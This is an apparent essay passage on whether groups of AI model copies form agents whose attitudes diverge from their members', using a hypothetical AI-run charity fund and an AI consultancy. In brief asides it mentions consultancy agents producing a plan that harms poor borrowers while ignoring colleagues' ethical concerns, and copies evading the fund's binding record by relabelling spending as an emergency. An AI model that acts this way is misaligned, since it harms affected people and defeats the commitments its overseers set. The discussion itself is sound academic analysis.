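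If the lone copies' ratings rose as much as the groups', the shift would not depend on discussion, and a lone model would reach the same position given time. If the lone copies stayed near their first ratings while the groups' ratings rose, the shift would require interaction. If both rose but the groups' ratings rose further, the difference would measure how much discussion adds to the model's own drift.

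Further conditions could show which part of discussion matters. A lone copy could read the first answers of two fresh copies that never reply to it. If its rating rose as much as in a real discussion, seeing other opinions would be enough to produce the rise. Another copy could read its own earlier arguments under a colleague's name. If this changed its rating more than reading the same arguments as its own, the model would be responding to who seems to be speaking.

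The analysis would have to treat each discussion as one observation, because copies that have read the same messages no longer give independent ratings. Keshmirian and colleagues' main statistical model has no term for which discussion a rating came from, so it may overstate the certainty of their result. The results should include the full range of ratings as well as the average, because discussion could turn a spread of opinions into unanimity and still produce the same average as the lone copies, as in the example with two agents pulled towards the same point.

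## When a group's result counts as an attitude of the group

A stampede has a direction, but the crowd itself doesn't want to go that way. Similarly, when a group of copies settles on a word or delivers a harsh report that no copy would have produced alone, the result may just be something that happened among the copies, not a view the group holds.

### Three kinds of collective attitude

List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, points out that people use phrases like "what the group thinks" for quite different things.

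An *aggregate* attitude is a summary of what individuals think, such as public opinion according to a poll. It depends on the rule for summarizing, and the individuals need not know one another. The summary can also come from behavior, as in the Iowa election market, where people trade a bet that pays a dollar if a certain candidate wins. If the bet sells for 60 cents, the market's aggregate estimate of that candidate's chance of winning is 60 per cent.

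A *common* attitude is one that every member holds while believing that all the others hold it, that all the others believe this too, and so on. Money keeps its value because people have a belief of this kind about it. Sometimes people believe that the others hold an attitude that they don't hold themselves. List cites research on students who think that others are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are, so the drinking can continue even though many participants privately dislike it.

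A *corporate* attitude belongs to the group as an agent, just as a person's belief belongs to the person and not to a set of neurons. For example, a state can act on intelligence about matters most of its citizens have never thought about.

Strict divergence, where the group holds an attitude that no member holds, makes most sense for corporate attitudes. A common attitude is by definition one that every member holds, so it cannot diverge in this way. An aggregate attitude can be a figure that nobody gave, as when one person says 20 per cent, another says 80 and the average is 50, but this difference results only from averaging.

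### What makes a group an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes an agent as having states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings in line with both. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives, as an example of an agent, a robot that finds fallen bottles on a table and sets them upright, whatever their size and position. A sunflower that turns with the sun isn't an agent, because it copes with too little variation.

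Pettit applies the same test to groups. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child are acting together. But we can't tell from how they are organized what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company or a club has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, so Pettit counts it as an agent and the people on the beach as individuals who cooperate.

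An agent must also be reasonably consistent. Groups can have lapses, as people do. But while we normally assume that a person is an agent, List puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a group is one. One way to meet it is to show that we can't explain what the group does without attributing beliefs and goals to it. List argues that this would give us a provisional reason to think the group really has them.

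### A word, a proposal and a vote

When a naming game ends with nearly every copy using the name M, the group has chosen M in aggregate. In Ashery and colleagues' version, M wasn't a common attitude, because each agent remembered only its own last five rounds and its prompt didn't mention a group. An agent might expect its next partner to say M without having any view about what the whole population expects. De Marzo and colleagues showed their agents a list of everyone's opinions, which comes closer to a common attitude, but each agent would also have to know that the others had seen the list.

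M isn't a corporate attitude either. The points in the game go to individual agents. The population has no goal of its own and does nothing with the word. We can explain M's spread by how individual agents respond to their memories, and saying that the population wants M adds nothing to that explanation.

The AI consultancy that Shen and colleagues built is a better candidate. For each of ten client requests, it looked for information, divided up the work and delivered a document that answered the request. It helps to think of it as a firm that wants to satisfy its clients. Its communication director wrote the final proposal, and so was something like what Pettit, following Hobbes, calls a spokesperson, whose words settle what the group thinks. The experiment provides less evidence about consistency over time, since each proposal was a separate job.

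We can therefore reasonably say that the consultancy judged that the bank should look for customers in poor zip codes, but it doesn't follow that the consultancy thought it acceptable to harm poor borrowers. A group can produce a harmful plan because it weighed the harm and accepted it, or because weighing the harm was nobody's job. Someone could find out which by pointing out the harm. If the group then withdraws the plan, the harm was probably an oversight. If it keeps the plan and writes a better defense of it, the group has accepted the harm. The actual consultancies may fall between these cases, because some agents raised ethical concerns and others ignored their emails.

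A premise-by-premise vote among copies can produce a conclusion that every copy rejects, but the vote alone doesn't make this conclusion an attitude of the group. List describes such procedures as producing only "potential corporate attitudes", which become actual ones if the group functions as an agent. If three copies vote on the reasons for giving up a pay raise, and a program prints "give up the raise" and shuts down, the output guides nothing. If the company buys the safety equipment, and later votes treat the purchase as settled, the result works as an intention does. Pettit notes that the chairperson can announce the employees' intention as soon as the votes are in, although no employee yet intends to give up the raise. The employees form their own intentions to go along with it afterwards.

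Copies of a model may not form a group agent at all, because they may not know what their votes are for. Pettit holds that people can form a group agent only if they knowingly go along with its arrangements, even if they do so unwillingly. But he requires this because we hold people responsible for what they contribute, and he accepts that ants and bees form group agents without any such understanding. A company run by copies that each answer one question and never see the result might be an agent in the way that a beehive is.

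### Decisions made on different dates

So consistency over time matters a great deal, and Pettit argues that it forces groups to depart from their members' views. Consider a political party that decides by majority vote and, to keep things simple, won't borrow money:

| | March: raise taxes? | June: spend more on defense? | September: spend more on other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no, spend less |
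| Member B | no | no, spend less | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

Each member has a consistent plan. A would pay for more defense by cutting other spending, B would pay for more of the other spending by cutting defense, and C would raise taxes to pay for more of both. But if the party follows the majority on each question, it promises to spend more on both without raising taxes.

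In September, two of the party's three members want the new spending. The party can approve it and contradict itself, approve it and take back an earlier promise, or refuse it. People would ridicule the party for making contradictory promises. It can sometimes take back a promise, but nobody would take it seriously if it always did so. Pettit concludes that a group with a purpose has to let its past decisions settle many new questions, whatever its members now think about them.

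The problem of the three judges also arises in groups that never vote on reasons. The members may support each decision for different reasons, or for none that they could agree on, and the group later uses those decisions as premises.

In Pettit's example, the members disagree from the start and never change their minds. If all three shared A's opinions, every vote would follow A's plan and the party would have no problem. For copies, the more interesting case is a group whose members agree at every meeting but whose membership changes between meetings.

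### When fresh copies must follow a record

Suppose a charity lets copies of one model manage a fund of $100,000 for a year. At each meeting, three fresh copies see the current file and a record of earlier decisions. The fund's charter requires them to follow the record.

| Meeting | Current file | What all three copies want | Total committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A report on flood damage | Keep $40,000 in reserve until the end of the year | $40,000 |
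| June | An application from a school | Promise the school $50,000 | $90,000 |
| September | An application from a clinic | Give the clinic $30,000 | $120,000 if approved |

The September copies all think the clinic needs the money more than the reserve does. If they could decide again, they would keep only $20,000 in reserve. But the record leaves just $10,000, so the fund turns down the clinic's request.

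If the fund has a view about how large the reserve should be, it favors $40,000, while every current member favors $20,000. This is strict divergence, even though the copies agreed with one another within each of the March, June and September meetings. The March copies, which had just read about a flood, disagreed with the September copies, which had just read about a clinic. Divergence here requires some difference between dates, because if all the copies at all the meetings had the same consistent plan for the whole $100,000, their decisions could never conflict.

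Such differences are likely in practice. Trhlik and colleagues found that the same model trades one outcome against another at very different rates depending on the task. A human committee would remember the flood report in September, while fresh copies would know only what is in the record.

Whether the copies disagree with the fund depends on the question. If asked what the fund should do under its charter, they may well answer that it should turn the clinic down, much as a juror can apply a rule about evidence without believing the verdict. But they disagree with the fund about how large the reserve should be. The September copies might accept $40,000 as the right amount if the record showed that the March copies had studied the flood risk carefully. The copies diverge from the fund only while they follow the record without finding it convincing.

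To follow a record, the copies must also see it as their own. Pettit argues that the members of a group must think of its commitments as things "we" have decided, because knowing only that some group has made a decision gives nobody a reason to act on it. A new copy has no history with the fund, so it must learn from its prompt that it is acting for the fund.

On List's account, a group's beliefs and goals are whatever states guide its actions in the right way. The record of the $40,000 reserve does this because it determines how the fund spends its money at each meeting, whereas a record that nobody read would not. But an agent must also be able to change its mind when it gets new evidence. The March decision might have been based on a forecast of further floods that later proved wrong. If the fund still couldn't touch the reserve after that, it would only be following an old rule.

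A group is less likely to keep disagreeing with its members if they can revise its earlier decisions. Pettit describes a procedure in which members vote, check the result against their earlier votes and, if there is a conflict, decide which vote to give up. Under this procedure, the September copies could agree to release $20,000 of the reserve and pay the clinic, and the fund would no longer disagree with them. They would find it harder to break the promise to the school, which may already have hired a builder. Pettit thinks group agents probably need to be able to make such commitments to do their jobs. Copies that agree with one another are therefore most likely to keep disagreeing with their group when it has made promises to outsiders.

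### Objections to treating groups as agents

In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) argues that members can control what their group decides, so we should explain the decision by looking at the members. Moen's example is a committee that will give a junior academic tenure if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. As with the three judges, one member thinks the candidate is both, another accepts only the research, and the third accepts only the teaching. If they voted on the premises, the committee would therefore grant tenure against the wishes of two members.

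But those two members can predict this. If they care most about the outcome, each can vote "no" on both premises, and the committee will refuse tenure. If they care most about the reasons and the committee votes on tenure directly, they can vote "yes" so that the decision fits the reasons they accept. Moen shows that the result depends on what the members care about, whichever voting procedure the committee uses.

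List and Pettit recognize that members may vote strategically and suggest ways to make honest voting more attractive, but Moen doesn't expect these to work. In the 2023 paper, Pettit agrees that the members of a group remain ultimately in charge. That is compatible with the group having attitudes, since members could control a group and still give it a view that they don't hold.

Strategic voting can even create a new divergence between a group's views and its members' views. The committee's official view is now that the candidate is bad at both research and teaching, while two of the three members think the research is good and two think the teaching is good. Moen raises this as a further objection, because an agent's beliefs should generally be true and members can make their group accept things they know to be false. This seems a serious problem only for groups whose members often vote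 this way.

Moen assumes that the members know how the others will vote, but a copy that sees only one premise and doesn't know what the vote is for can't vote strategically about the conclusion. The charity's fund doesn't depend on a split vote, so honest voting doesn't create the divergence between the fund and its copies. The copies could still get around the record, for instance by calling the clinic's shortage an emergency and paying for it out of the reserve. If they routinely did this, Moen's explanation would fit the fund better than one that attributes a policy to it.

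Another objection is to the inference from List and Pettit's impossibility theorem to group agency. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) study how an international regulatory board reaches its judgments, and argue that groups can violate each of the theorem's conditions in ways that are easy to explain through their members. For example, a court that votes on the premises violates systematicity, because its verdict on liability doesn't depend only on what the judges think about liability, but we can still explain the verdict by the judges' votes and the procedure.

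List and Pettit accept that a group's judgments depend on its members, but they claim the connection is so complex that we have little chance of keeping track of a group, or of arguing with it, by looking at its individual members. Alexander and Morley answer that if this is only a practical difficulty, "irreducible" is the wrong word for it.

They seem right about the word, but a group that we can explain through its members may still have attitudes, as Sylvan accepts. The objection is more effective against the argument that we need group attitudes to explain what groups do. We clearly don't need them in a naming game, because one agent's response curve is enough to explain what the group does. In an AI consultancy, where nobody can measure the agents' responses as completely, it may be more practical to ask what the firm is trying to achieve.

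### Several members or one agent in many places

So far, three copies have counted as three members. Rovane (2014), in *Group Agency and Individualism*, gives a reason to doubt this. She describes an agent as a point of view from which someone or something tries to work out what would be best, given everything it thinks. This means removing contradictions, weighing priorities and drawing conclusions from all its thoughts together. An agent in this sense has *rational unity*, and it can be larger or smaller than one human being.

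Rovane's example is the philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Rovane would have required only a dissertation, while others wanted exams, logic or foreign languages. A vote would have produced a list of requirements but no shared reason for them. Instead, the members could discuss all the relevant considerations and work out together what followed. In that kind of discussion, some of Rovane's thinking belongs to the department's point of view rather than Rovane's own.

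If everyone in a group would reason the same way from the same starting point, any member can represent the rest. Rovane calls this a limiting case, because the group's point of view is then no different from its members'. The examples are the citizens imagined by Rousseau and Rawls, but the description also fits copies with identical contexts. Asking three such copies a question is much like asking one agent three times, and a split vote may only mean that the agent is undecided.

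Copies that each have part of the evidence are more like the scientists of the Manhattan Project, whom Robert Oppenheimer told to pool their findings instead of coming to meetings with fixed conclusions. Rovane regards the scientists as a single agent in that work, and the village leaders in the evacuation task might also be one if they reasoned together from all their facts. The scientists still had opinions and lives outside the project, but a copy that exists only for one meeting may have no separate point of view. If so, the group has no separate members whose attitudes could differ from its own.

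*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) offers another way to count AI agents. It identifies each instance by its user, history, tools and memory, much as an operating system gives each running program its own number. By this standard, the fund has had nine instances by September. *Position* (2025) warns that text alone may not be enough to count agents. If a simple agent has no memory or tools, an observer can't tell whether two queries reached the same agent or two different ones.

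Chalmers suggests counting *threads*, which Beckmann and Butlin describe as sequences of instances that take over a conversation from one another. The September copies receive the fund's record but not the conversation that produced it, so they probably belong to new threads.

Arbel and colleagues want to count AIs in a way that lets the law hold them accountable, so they look for lasting units with coherent goals. They argue that models, instances and threads aren't reliably such units, because copies can share goals or work against one another. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which people would own and AIs would run, with its own money and computing power. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others might waste its resources. Corporations that shared control with the wrong AIs would tend to run out of money. Arbel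 and colleagues expect the surviving corporations to behave as coherent agents, although some of their lower-level AIs may not share the corporation's goals.

If the charity's fund were such a corporation, the law could treat it as one agent, and it could still disagree with all the copies running it in September. On Rovane's account, the copies from all three meetings might instead form a single agent, provided they were committed to making their decisions fit together. The September copies' wish to shrink the reserve would then be more like a person's temptation to break a budget than a disagreement between a group and its members.
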